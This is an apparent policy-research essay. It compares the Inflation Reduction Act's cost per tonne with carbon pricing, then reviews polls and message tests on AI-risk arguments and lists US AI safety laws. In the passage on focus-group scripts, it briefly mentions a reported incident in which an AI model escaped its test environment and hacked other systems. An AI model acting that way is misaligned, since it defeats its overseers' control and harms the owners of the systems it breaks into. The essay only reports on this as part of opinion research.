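Bistline, Blanford and colleagues (2023), in *Emissions and Energy Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act*, compared nine models. Those that covered the whole economy projected that US emissions in 2035 would be 43% to 48% below their 2005 level with the act, and 27% to 35% below it without. For 2030 the ranges were 33% to 40% with the act and 25% to 31% without, so the act alone would not have met the country's target of cutting emissions by at least half. On average, electricity accounted for 64% of the extra cuts in 2030. The models included obstacles such as slow grid expansion only to a limited extent, so the projected cuts may be too large, but they also left out some of the act's smaller programmes.

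Across the nine models, the average cost of the act's incentives ranged from $27 to $102 a tonne, with a mean of $61. Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram (2023), in *Economic Implications of the Climate Provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act*, looked more closely at electricity, using a model from the Electric Power Research Institute. They estimated the extra costs to companies and the government through 2050 at $420 billion to $570 billion, depending on the discount rate. Dividing by 9.4 billion tonnes of abatement gives $45 to $61 a tonne. They then modelled a carbon price on power stations, set so that emissions in every year matched those under the incentives. Its average cost was about $10 a tonne.

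The two policies would lead to quite different power systems in 2035:

| | With the act | With the carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| Coal's share of electricity, including plants with carbon capture | 11% | 4% |
| Gas | 18% | 34% |
| Wind and solar | 41% | 32% |
| Cost of generating a megawatt-hour, as customers pay it | $52 | $62 |
| Average cost per tonne avoided | $45–61 | $10 |

The carbon price is so cheap because much of the abatement comes from replacing coal with gas. But gas plants emit carbon dioxide too, so a country aiming for almost no emissions would eventually have to replace them, and the gap in cost would probably narrow. The carbon price would also make generation 20% more expensive than the act would, and people would see that on their bills.

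A larger gap is still in circulation. The blog Conversable Economist reported that the act would cost $83 a tonne and a carbon tax $12 to $15, using a conference draft of the same paper. The revised paper lowered the figure for the act. It also replaced the $12 to $15, which was the cost of the most expensive tonne that the carbon price would avoid, with the $10 average, because an average for one policy belongs beside an average for the other. (The $780 billion of electricity credits that the model expects through 2040 comes to $83 for each of the 9.4 billion tonnes, so the draft may have used fiscal cost.)

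The revised figure also depends on the method. Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram discounted future costs but not future emissions, and discounting both would raise the act's cost to between $88 and $94 a tonne. Even so, they concluded that the credits were probably worth having. They cite recent estimates that put the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, at $120 to $400 in 2030.

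Simpler calculations divide government spending by tons of emissions cut. Legal Planet's *The IRA's Implicit Cost of Carbon* (2023) divided $379 billion by 6.3 billion tons and got about $60 a ton. That figure is similar to the model results, but it measures fiscal cost. *The Abatement Costs of the IRA Energy Subsidies Are Rising*, from the free-market R Street Institute, did the same kind of calculation for the clean-electricity credits. It found that the cost per ton was rising because spending forecasts had grown while the law was falling short of its emission targets.

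### Why the budget estimates grew

In 2022 Congress's official estimators expected the climate tax credits to cost $271 billion through 2031, and direct spending to add another $121 billion. Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram's central estimate for the credits was $781 billion, and their other scenarios ranged from $244 billion to $1.07 trillion. The official estimate for the electricity credits rose from $174 billion in 2022 to $468 billion a year later, according to slides by the economist Burtraw (2023).

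Most of the credits were uncapped, and the two cost estimates differed most on electric cars. The official estimate for clean vehicles was $14 billion, and the model's was $390 billion. If every electric car sold in 2030 qualified for the full credit, the official figure would imply that electric cars made up only 1% of sales that year, although they had already reached about 7% in 2022. The estimators presumably expected the rules on batteries and minerals to exclude most electric cars. But in March 2023 the Treasury confirmed that companies leasing cars to consumers could claim up to $7,500 per car without meeting those rules or the limits on price and income.

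The estimates for carbon capture also differed widely, at $3 billion in the official estimate and $100 billion in the model. The electricity credits could also last well beyond the ten-year budget period. They would begin to phase out after 2032 or when emissions from power stations had fallen to a quarter of their 2022 level, whichever came later.

Higher spending reduced emissions further. When Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram limited spending on the electricity credits to the official 2022 estimate, emissions in 2030 were only 30% below the 2005 level, compared with 35% under the law as written and 29% with no law. But a lower total bill didn't necessarily mean a lower cost per tonne. In the scenario with the lowest total bill, high interest rates and equipment costs discouraged companies from building, and each tonne of abatement cost $61 to $87, more than in the central scenario.

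### Paying for cars that people would have bought

In the same model, electric cars make up 44% of new car sales in 2030 with the act and 32% without it. Of every 100 new cars sold, the treasury would subsidise 44 to get 12 extra electric ones. At the full credit of $7,500, each extra car would cost it $27,500. A separate study that the three economists cite, by Cole and colleagues, estimated that 40% to 57% of the car credits would go to people who would have bought an electric car anyway. The study estimated that the credits and subsidies for charging stations would together cost $95 a tonne. The electricity subsidies did somewhat better, since a little over half of the clean capacity in the model would have been built without the act.

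These are all projections. We have better direct measurements of how people use electric cars than of whether the credit made them buy one. Charging data from California through 2019 showed that people drove electric cars substantially less than petrol cars. Many of the electric cars were probably second cars, which replace less petrol than a household's only car would.

The end of the car credits in September 2025 lets researchers measure their effect on sales, though buyers who hurried to beat the deadline will make the drop look larger than it was. Some evidence on factories is already available in the Roosevelt Institute's *Where America’s Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand*, which reports that 49% of the new manufacturing projects announced since the 2025 law are going ahead without the full credits. That suggests a good deal of investment doesn't depend on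 them, but the figure excludes projects that companies never announced.

### What carbon prices have achieved

Researchers have had much longer to study carbon prices. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 carbon prices and found that introducing one cut emissions by an average of 10.4% compared with what would have happened otherwise. The average fell to 6.8% when the researchers used only estimates with enough statistical power, to correct for journals' preference for positive results.

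The EU's carbon market cut emissions by 7.3% and British Columbia's carbon tax cut them by 5.4%, at average prices of about $20 and $18 a tonne over the years studied. China's regional trial schemes cut them by 13.1%, although their prices were mostly below $10. Differences in price did not explain why some schemes worked better than others, perhaps because some places have many cheap ways to cut emissions and others have few. Most of the evidence covers the early years of a carbon price, and only nine studies estimated how emissions respond to the price level, so the evidence is little help in predicting what a price of $100 would do.

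Projections for the Inflation Reduction Act imply a larger effect than these, with US emissions in 2030 about an eighth lower than they would be without the act. But those projections assume that a very large programme would run as planned, and it did so for less than three years. The carbon price effects were measured in real schemes, which mostly charged very little and were weakened by whatever exemptions politicians had to grant.

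Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, studied the different instruments together. They first looked across 41 countries for sudden, large falls in a sector's emissions that did not also occur in similar countries, and found 69. They then searched a database of about 1,500 policies for any that a government had introduced or tightened within two years of each fall, and found at least one in 63 cases.

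In 70% of those cases, governments used two or more policies, and most instruments did better in combination. In the buildings sector, for example, emissions fell by about 32% when bans and phase-outs were part of a mix and 13% when they were used alone. Taxes on carbon or fuel were the exception and did about as well or better alone. In the electricity sectors of rich countries, subsidies were never the only policy behind a large fall. In Britain, for example, power-sector emissions fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the government had combined a minimum carbon price with subsidies for renewables, tighter pollution standards and an announced end to coal power.

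The other 1,400 or so policies may still have worked, because the method can detect only falls in emissions of at least 4.5% to 13%, depending on the sector. It would miss a subsidy that worked gradually over a decade. It also can't separate the effects of individual policies in a mix. The pattern was different in developing countries. OECD's *What works* (2025) notes that carbon prices there have not consistently cut emissions from electricity, partly because the prices were too low.

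Combining subsidies with a carbon price might also win support more easily than a carbon price alone. Burtraw's modelling suggests that the act's credits and a cap on power station emissions could together have met the US target for 2030 without raising electricity prices above what they would have been with neither policy. The subsidy would hold prices down while the cap accounted for more of the emissions cuts, and selling permits would more than cover the additional cost of the credits.

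### Cheaper technology abroad

All these costs per tonne leave out effects in other countries. Manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, which economists call learning by doing. Some of the benefit goes to rival companies and foreign customers, so no company has enough reason to pay for the learning, and a subsidy can make up the difference. If American credits make batteries cheaper, people in India and Brazil will buy more of them, and the emissions this avoids will not appear in any model of the United States.

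Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram agree that this is the best economic argument for subsidies. In their theoretical model, the ideal climate policy is a carbon price with no clean-energy subsidy, unless learning by doing is strong.

The act costs $53 a tonne at the middle of their range, compared with $10 for the carbon price. If every tonne avoided in the United States led to another avoided abroad, the act's cost would fall to about $26 a tonne. To match the carbon price, each American tonne would have to lead to more than four abroad, or about 40 billion tonnes by 2050. That is around 1.5 billion tonnes a year, a little under a quarter of US emissions in 2005, which is a lot to expect from one country's tax credits, though not impossible.

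But a carbon price would produce learning as well. In the model, it raises wind and solar to 32% of electricity by 2035, compared with 41% under the act, so the subsidies should be credited only with the learning from the difference. Wind and solar are also fairly mature, and manufacturers probably learn less from an extra wind farm now than they did twenty years ago. The case for subsidies is better for newer technologies such as clean hydrogen, but their costs are also less certain to fall.

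The act's preference for American-made parts may help a new industry reach an efficient size, or it may just make clean energy more expensive. It also puts pressure on the EU and Canada, whose companies pay carbon prices and compete with subsidised American ones. Some of the climate benefit would disappear if those governments weakened their carbon prices in response, but the benefit might grow if they introduced their own subsidies.

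### Emissions after the repeal

In 2024 the research firm Rhodium Group projected that US emissions in 2035 would be 38% to 56% below their 2005 level. A year later it projected 26% to 35%, according to Latitude Media's *Where do US emissions go from here*. Changes to the credits account for only part of this difference, because the Trump administration was also abandoning emission rules for vehicles and power stations, and new data centres were expected to need much more electricity.

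*Taking Stock 2026*, Rhodium's latest outlook (Kolus, King and colleagues 2026), projects emissions cuts of 26% to 29% by 2030 and 27% to 41% by 2040. The 2030 range falls inside the 25% to 31% that the nine models projected in 2023 for a country without the Inflation Reduction Act. This doesn't prove that the act achieved nothing, because the two studies make different assumptions about electricity demand and much else. The expiring credits are still having an effect, as developers rush to claim them. Kolus and colleagues expect companies to add about 50 gigawatts of solar, wind and storage a year through 2030, matching the 2025 record.

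After 2030, the amount of renewable capacity companies add depends on prices that no law controls. If gas is expensive and clean technology keeps getting cheaper, they add 53 gigawatts a year, even though most of the credits have expired. If gas is cheap and clean technology stays expensive, they add only 3 gigawatts a year. Long-lasting credits would have bought much more additional abatement in the second case than in the first.

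Rhodium Group's *US Greenhouse Gas Emissions 2025* estimates that actual emissions rose 2.4% in 2025, after two years of decline. The car credits were available for most of that year and the main electricity credits for all of it. But one year's rise can't show that the credits failed, because emissions might have risen more without them.

### How much is a better chance of passing worth?

A policy that never passes avoids no emissions, however efficient it would have been. The expected gain from proposing one is roughly

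chance of passing × share of the planned cuts that it delivers before repeal × planned tonnes × (value of avoiding a tonne − cost of avoiding it).

Suppose that both policies would cut the same 9.4 billion tonnes if they passed and lasted, at $53 a tonne for the subsidy and $10 for the carbon price. How much the difference in cost matters then depends on the value of a tonne:

| Value of avoiding a tonne | Net gain per tonne, subsidy | Net gain per tonne, carbon price | Carbon price is the better bet if its chance of passing and lasting is at least |
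|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $7 | $50 | 14% of the subsidy's |
| $120 | $67 | $110 | 61% of the subsidy's |
| $200 | $147 | $190 | 77% of the subsidy's |
| $400 | $347 | $390 | 89% of the subsidy's |

If each tonne emitted does $200 of harm, close to the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency used in 2022, the carbon price is only about 29% more valuable than the subsidies, though it costs less than a fifth as much. The more harm a tonne does, the more important it is to pass some policy rather than hold out for the most efficient one. Someone who accepts Martin Weitzman's argument about catastrophe therefore has more reason than most people to settle for an expensive policy that can pass.

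How likely each policy is to last can also change the answer. Suppose a subsidy has a 50% chance of passing and delivers half of its planned emissions cuts before a later Congress weakens it, while a carbon price has a 10% chance of passing and would deliver 80% of its planned cuts if passed. The assumption about the subsidy may be too pessimistic, since MIT CEEPR (2026), a university research centre, points out that most of the 2022 credits outlasted the repeal effort. At $200 a tonne, the expected gain is about $345 billion for the subsidy and $143 billion for the carbon price. The carbon price has the higher expected gain only if its chance of passing is above about 24%.

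That threshold was once within reach. Gillingham (2023), in *Discussant Remarks* on the Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram paper, described the 2009 cap-and-trade bill as "a vote or two away from passing". Meng and Rode estimated its chance of passing at 42%, well above 24%, though Theda Skocpol's account of the Senate suggests the real chance was lower. By 2021, carbon pricing was in trouble even among Democrats in Congress, and its chance of passing was probably far below 24%.

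## How do people respond to extinction, jobs, child-safety and security arguments about AI?

Some people who want AI safety laws think campaigners should stop leading with the risk of extinction. Their best evidence is two message tests in which the extinction message was the least effective at making people willing to act. But in other studies, extinction stories made people more worried about AI, and large majorities in polls favour safety rules.

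These results are compatible because they measure different things. A bus driver answering a survey about AI might say she is somewhat worried that it could threaten humanity, which pollsters count as concern. She also agrees that companies should have to test their models before release, which is support for a rule. Asked to pick the five issues that matter most to her, she chooses rent, petrol prices, healthcare, schools and crime, so AI has low salience for her. She then declines to sign a petition, so she is not willing to act. A campaigner could quote her first two answers as proof that the public wants AI safety laws, and a lobbyist could quote the other two as proof that politicians can ignore the subject.

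### Concern

In September 2026, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The question's wording was "could potentially", so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A warning about misuse therefore starts with a larger audience than one about AI escaping control.

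Concern about AI in general is also common. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of adults held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, conducted the poll. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random, all of which found more negative than positive views. In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

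It is less clear whether fear of losing control of AI has grown. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the essay by a tech founder, states that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. It cites a survey by the Seismic Foundation, which wants to build public pressure for AI regulation. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), two of whom work at the foundation, cite its survey in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* as one of several in which the concern held steady at around 60%. The two accounts may rest on different survey questions. Either way, the reported fall is weak evidence that warnings put people off.

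Critics of the extinction argument often complain that it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments on a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions, which were about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read no headlines.

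The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline statistically significant result, but the larger third experiment found no such effect. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, even after reading about extinction.

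Hoes and Gilardi ran these experiments in the first half of 2024, and people may find a catastrophe easier to imagine now that AI is much more capable. Their results are fairly good evidence against the complaint about distraction. They don't show whether the headlines changed what people wanted governments to do, because the article focuses on how people rated the risks.

Longer exposure to the argument may have more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised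 their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

The respondents had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and the survey had no comparison group. But the difference between newcomers and experts fits Bernauer and McGrath's work on climate messages, since they expected framing to work best on people who know little.

Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. This finding is about concern, so it doesn't conflict with the group's separate finding, discussed below, about what makes people act.

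### Support for rules

Americans favour AI safety rules by wide margins however pollsters word the question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in eight different ways about federal oversight of advanced AI. The institute, which favours regulation, ran the poll itself in June.

| What voters considered | For oversight | Against it, or for the alternative |
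|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| A focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
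| National-security testing by the federal government | 59% | 23% |

The policies and the alternatives change from row to row along with the wording, so this isn't a framing experiment. The 78% is probably high partly because the alternative, "no regulation", is unattractive. But that question's description of mandatory standards mentioned preventing AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control, so voters gave the most support to a measure described partly in terms of catastrophe.

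In the same poll, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. The true figure is probably lower, since people tend to agree with survey statements, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing with this one. Even after a large correction for this, it seems unlikely that most voters reject the argument.

University polls with randomly chosen samples found similar results. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults said protecting American workers should be an important priority for the government's approach to AI, and about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. Neither aim seems to be a stronger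 reason than the other to support government action.

Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was to allow them with safety standards and help for displaced workers, support for the ban fell to 38%. That 19-point drop is much larger than the effect of any message on policy support in the big climate trials.

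#### A randomised test in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the Swedish political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a newer conjoint experiment. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI, which varied at random in whether they aimed for safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and set national or international rules.

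A proposal aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation (roughly 56% against 44%). The other two features each made a difference of about 3 points. People chose safety more often in every country, though in China the difference could have been due to chance.

People made these choices for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, after reading about the benefits and risks in each area. The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three. If jobs were a much better reason for regulation than weapons, that preference should have been stronger for the workplace. The comparison isn't exact, because a description of workplace AI is milder than a campaign about mass unemployment. Political ideology made no difference to the choice, but people who saw AI as riskier cared more about safety. This suggests campaigners might raise support by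 raising concern, although people who already wanted strict rules may be more inclined to call AI risky.

#### Security and child safety

Security arguments appeal somewhat more to Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware. The gap was 9 points for national-security testing and 6 points for cybersecurity requirements. Only about 340 Republicans took part, so differences smaller than roughly 10 points could be due to chance. The parties were within 6 points of each other on the main safety measures, which reduces the need for a separate argument aimed at Republicans.

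"Security" also covers several different fears. For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the progressive polling project Navigator Research asked people for their two main concerns about AI. Safety and security came first with 44%, ahead of the economy and society, at 35% each. But that answer combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, so someone who chose it may have been thinking of phone scams.

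Child safety seems to attract broader support, although the polling evidence is indirect. In May 2025 Echelon Insights surveyed likely voters for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Nearly three in five opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation, according to a collection of polls by Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules. A larger share, 81%, agreed that Congress should not stop states from enforcing laws that protect children's safety and privacy online. Mentioning children probably helped, but the second question also covered much more than AI and asked people to agree with a statement.

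#### What made catastrophe believable

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened, so researchers could see which sentences they liked. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name Engagious' client.

The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to future catastrophes, and ended with proposals such as government testing and a "kill switch". In the first round, participants supported all six proposals whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The part about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

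For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a recent incident in which an AI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that earlier groups had dismissed as scaremongering seemed plausible to these participants.

The firm changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including a new admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not deserve all the credit. The groups were also too small to represent voters in general. But the result suggests a reason why extinction messages do badly in surveys. A short message usually asserts that a catastrophe could happen without giving the reader any grounds to believe it. Conservatives, in particular, had little reason to trust the head of an AI company. (Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans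 have little or no trust in such people.)

Participants already supported the proposals in the first round, so they didn't need the incident to persuade them. It may be more useful for convincing people that the issue is urgent.

### Salience

AI is still a minor issue for most voters, but it has risen quickly. Navigator regularly asks Americans which five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, about level with crime and taxes. Inflation and the cost of living had 61%, jobs and the economy 44%, and healthcare 41%.

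Over the same ten months, the share who wanted more regulation of AI rose by only 6 points, to 66%. Most of the people who now call AI a priority probably already favoured regulation. AI's rise as a priority may matter more to politicians than the rise in support for regulation, because voters are more likely to punish a politician who ignores an issue they rank near the top.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, companies and political insiders decide what happens. They report that in June 2025, people in the United States and four European countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Their argument fits what happened to the clean-energy tax credits, which Republicans in Congress could cut partly because few voters had noticed them.

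Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Interest in "AI extinction" rose briefly in May 2023, when leading scientists and executives signed a statement about the risk, but it stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot was widely reported. This is the best evidence that harm to children can draw attention to AI rules, but it comes from a single burst of news coverage, and the researchers warn that search data is volatile and a poor guide to lasting interest.

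No message test in this field has measured salience over time, and doing so would be difficult. Reading a paragraph about jobs is unlikely to make someone rank AI above the cost of living for longer than the survey lasts. The rise in salience in autumn 2026 followed prominent warnings about AI agents out of human control, according to Quinnipiac's background to its poll. If those warnings caused the rise, news about loss of control can also raise salience. But the cause is uncertain, because elections, job losses and disputes over data centres were also in the news.

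### Willingness to act

The case against leading with extinction rests mainly on studies of people's willingness to act. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

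Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and asked which would do most to make the person act, for example by signing a petition, and which would do least. The average person saw each message about three times. A message's score depends on how often people picked it as best and as worst.

This method, called maximum difference scaling or best-worst scaling, is good at revealing small preferences. When people rate messages from 1 to 10 instead, they often give everything a 7. But the scores only show how the messages compare with each other. Suppose that out of every 100 readers, a message about jobs would get 30 to sign a petition, one about children 29, one about weapons 28 and one about extinction 27. If all readers can sense these differences, they all pick jobs as best and extinction as worst. Extinction then gets the lowest possible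 score, even though it would get 90% as many signatures as jobs. The ranking would be the same if the numbers were 30, 20, 10 and 0.

Arguments about jobs came first on average, with children a strong second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall. The abstract describes it as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

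Three messages are also a small sample for judging a theme. One message about mental health, in which a person described AI as a good therapist until it made them doubt reality, scored so badly that it pulled down the whole theme, though the other two were about average. Better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher too, particularly if they had described a real incident. The three messages about children got the most consistent scores, so the results for that theme seem to depend least on wording.

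People were also predicting what would move them, and such predictions can be wrong, as the Extinction Rebellion trial on Facebook suggested.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why the extinction argument is weak. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues draw all three from research on other subjects and acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly on messages about AI risk.

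#### The British trial

Social Change Lab's trial in March 2026 came closer to measuring real action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives an account of it, though its author uses the results to argue against the extinction message. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. By the end, more than a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Here are the results next to the American ones:

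| Theme | American test, 2025 | British trial, 2026 (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | First of six | 58 |
| Children | Second of six | Not tested separately |
| Harm to relationships | Not tested | 38 |
| Extinction | Last of six | 14 |

The top score is exactly 100, which suggests the researchers scaled the index to the most effective theme. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. An index like this can make small differences look large, and the essay doesn't report how many people signed the petition after reading about each harm.

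Social Change Lab had asked for $52,750 for a project of this kind on Manifund, a website where donors fund research and charitable projects. It planned to have eight groups in each country. If the British trial followed that plan, each group had about 430 people. With roughly a quarter of them signing, the rates in two groups would have to differ by about 6 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

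The organisation's funders in the previous year included the Climate Emergency Fund, the craigslist Charitable Fund, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust. The climate funding might make readers doubt the finding that environmental harm was the best message, but the researchers had registered their plan in advance, which limits how much anyone's hopes could influence the analysis.

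Extinction came last in both studies, and because they used different methods in different countries, that agreement is better evidence than either result alone. Jobs came first in the American test but scored only 58 in Britain. The American test had no environmental message to compete with jobs, which explains part of the difference. The method may also matter, because Americans compared messages side by side and may have picked the subject that worried them most. Their choices would then reflect concern more than willingness to act.

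Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups support this reading. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who fears losing work to AI may take a course instead of signing a petition. A data centre is different because a council can block its construction.

The environmental result may not transfer to the United States. AP-NORC found that Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about whether the government should prioritise reducing AI's environmental harm than about jobs or human control. A message that works very well for recruiting activists can still be a poor choice for a bill that needs votes from both parties. In many American towns, though, people from both parties are concerned about data centres, perhaps because they are thinking more about their own water and electricity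 bills than about the climate.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening and on harms to others, especially people they felt responsible for. The link with anger doesn't prove that making people angry makes them act, because those who were already politically active may also be quicker to anger.

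#### Marches and petitions

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* finds the same pattern outside surveys. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction risk, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project was dropped.

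The comparison is unfair to the protesters, because signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes most of a day. It is also a poor test of the extinction message. Transformer reports that PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group with broader aims, and that many marchers talked about data centres, artists' livelihoods or the power of technology companies. The organisers had combined these causes deliberately. PauseAI's previous London protest had attracted only a few dozen people, so the wider coalition may have increased turnout, although AI had also become a bigger news story by then.

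### When opponents answer

Many of these studies recruited people through opt-in panels, which anyone can join, often for small payments. Roser leaves such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll he cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

The AI Policy Institute and the American message test both used opt-in panels. This matters less for the findings on concern and support, because Quinnipiac and AP-NORC used random samples and also found large majorities. The message tests have no such check. An unrepresentative sample can still give a valid comparison between messages if panel members respond to them much as other people do, but people who answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to say they would sign something.

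A bigger problem is that most participants heard only one side. The AI Policy Institute did better than most by pairing many of its options with a lighter-touch alternative. Support held up, but a sentence in a survey is a weak test of whether it would survive an opposing campaign.

Engagious also tested an opposing script, which promised that AI would bring huge improvements in health, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of the claims, including that AI would solve its own energy problem or make an ideal tutor for children. Real opponents of regulation can choose better arguments. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies, tested ways to win people over to AI in a randomised study of 2,004 British adults. A modest promise of shorter waiting times and better service in the National Health Service worked better than dramatic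 visions of a transformed society.

An industry campaign that followed this advice would be harder to rebut than the script Engagious tested. It could tell voters that a safety law would delay a tool their local hospital needs. In Navigator's poll, 50% of Americans named health and science among the things that made them most hopeful about AI, so many would be open to that argument.

Surveys also tend to be vague about the costs of safety rules. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development, which many people might welcome. The French survey on carbon taxes found much lower approval when the question spelled out the costs. Most AI safety rules would apply to a few large companies, so opponents may struggle to point to a cost as visible as the price of petrol. Support could fall less than it did for carbon taxes, but no experiment has tested this by giving people a realistic estimate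 of the cost.

Opponents of AI safety laws can also use the security argument. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that if the United States restrained its own companies, nothing would restrain China. Republicans used energy security both to defend and to attack the clean-energy tax credits in 2025, and both sides of a debate about AI could use national security just as easily. Most of the men who raised the objection wanted a binding international agreement, which supporters of a domestic safety law would find much harder to promise.

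## Which AI safety laws have passed, and on what arguments?

The extinction argument came last in both tests of which arguments make people act on AI, but legislators have passed laws on similar grounds. California, New York and Illinois now have laws about catastrophes that could be caused by frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. These laws mainly require large AI companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. They don't forbid companies to release dangerous models. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have forbidden this, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

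| Measure | Stated ground | What it does | Who bears the cost | Main opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophe | Safety duties before training, a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, audits | Developers of the costliest models, cloud-computing firms | OpenAI, Meta, Google, business groups | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe, innovation | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Mainly the largest developers | Business and technology trade groups | In force since January 2026 |
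| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Similar, with faster reporting and a new state office | Mainly the largest developers | Technology companies, venture capitalists | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophe | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Mainly the largest developers | TechNet, a trade group, over the audits | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Child safety, suicide prevention | Rules for companion chatbots | Companies that run them | Technology trade groups, at first | In force since January 2026 |
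| Local data-centre votes, November 2026 | Utility bills, water, pollution | Various limits on construction | Data-centre developers | The data-centre industry | Nearly all went against the industry |

Companies bear the direct cost in every row of the table, so households don't see a charge as they do with a carbon tax on petrol. But as with carbon taxes, a few rich companies have a lot to lose.

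### What changed between SB 1047 and SB 53

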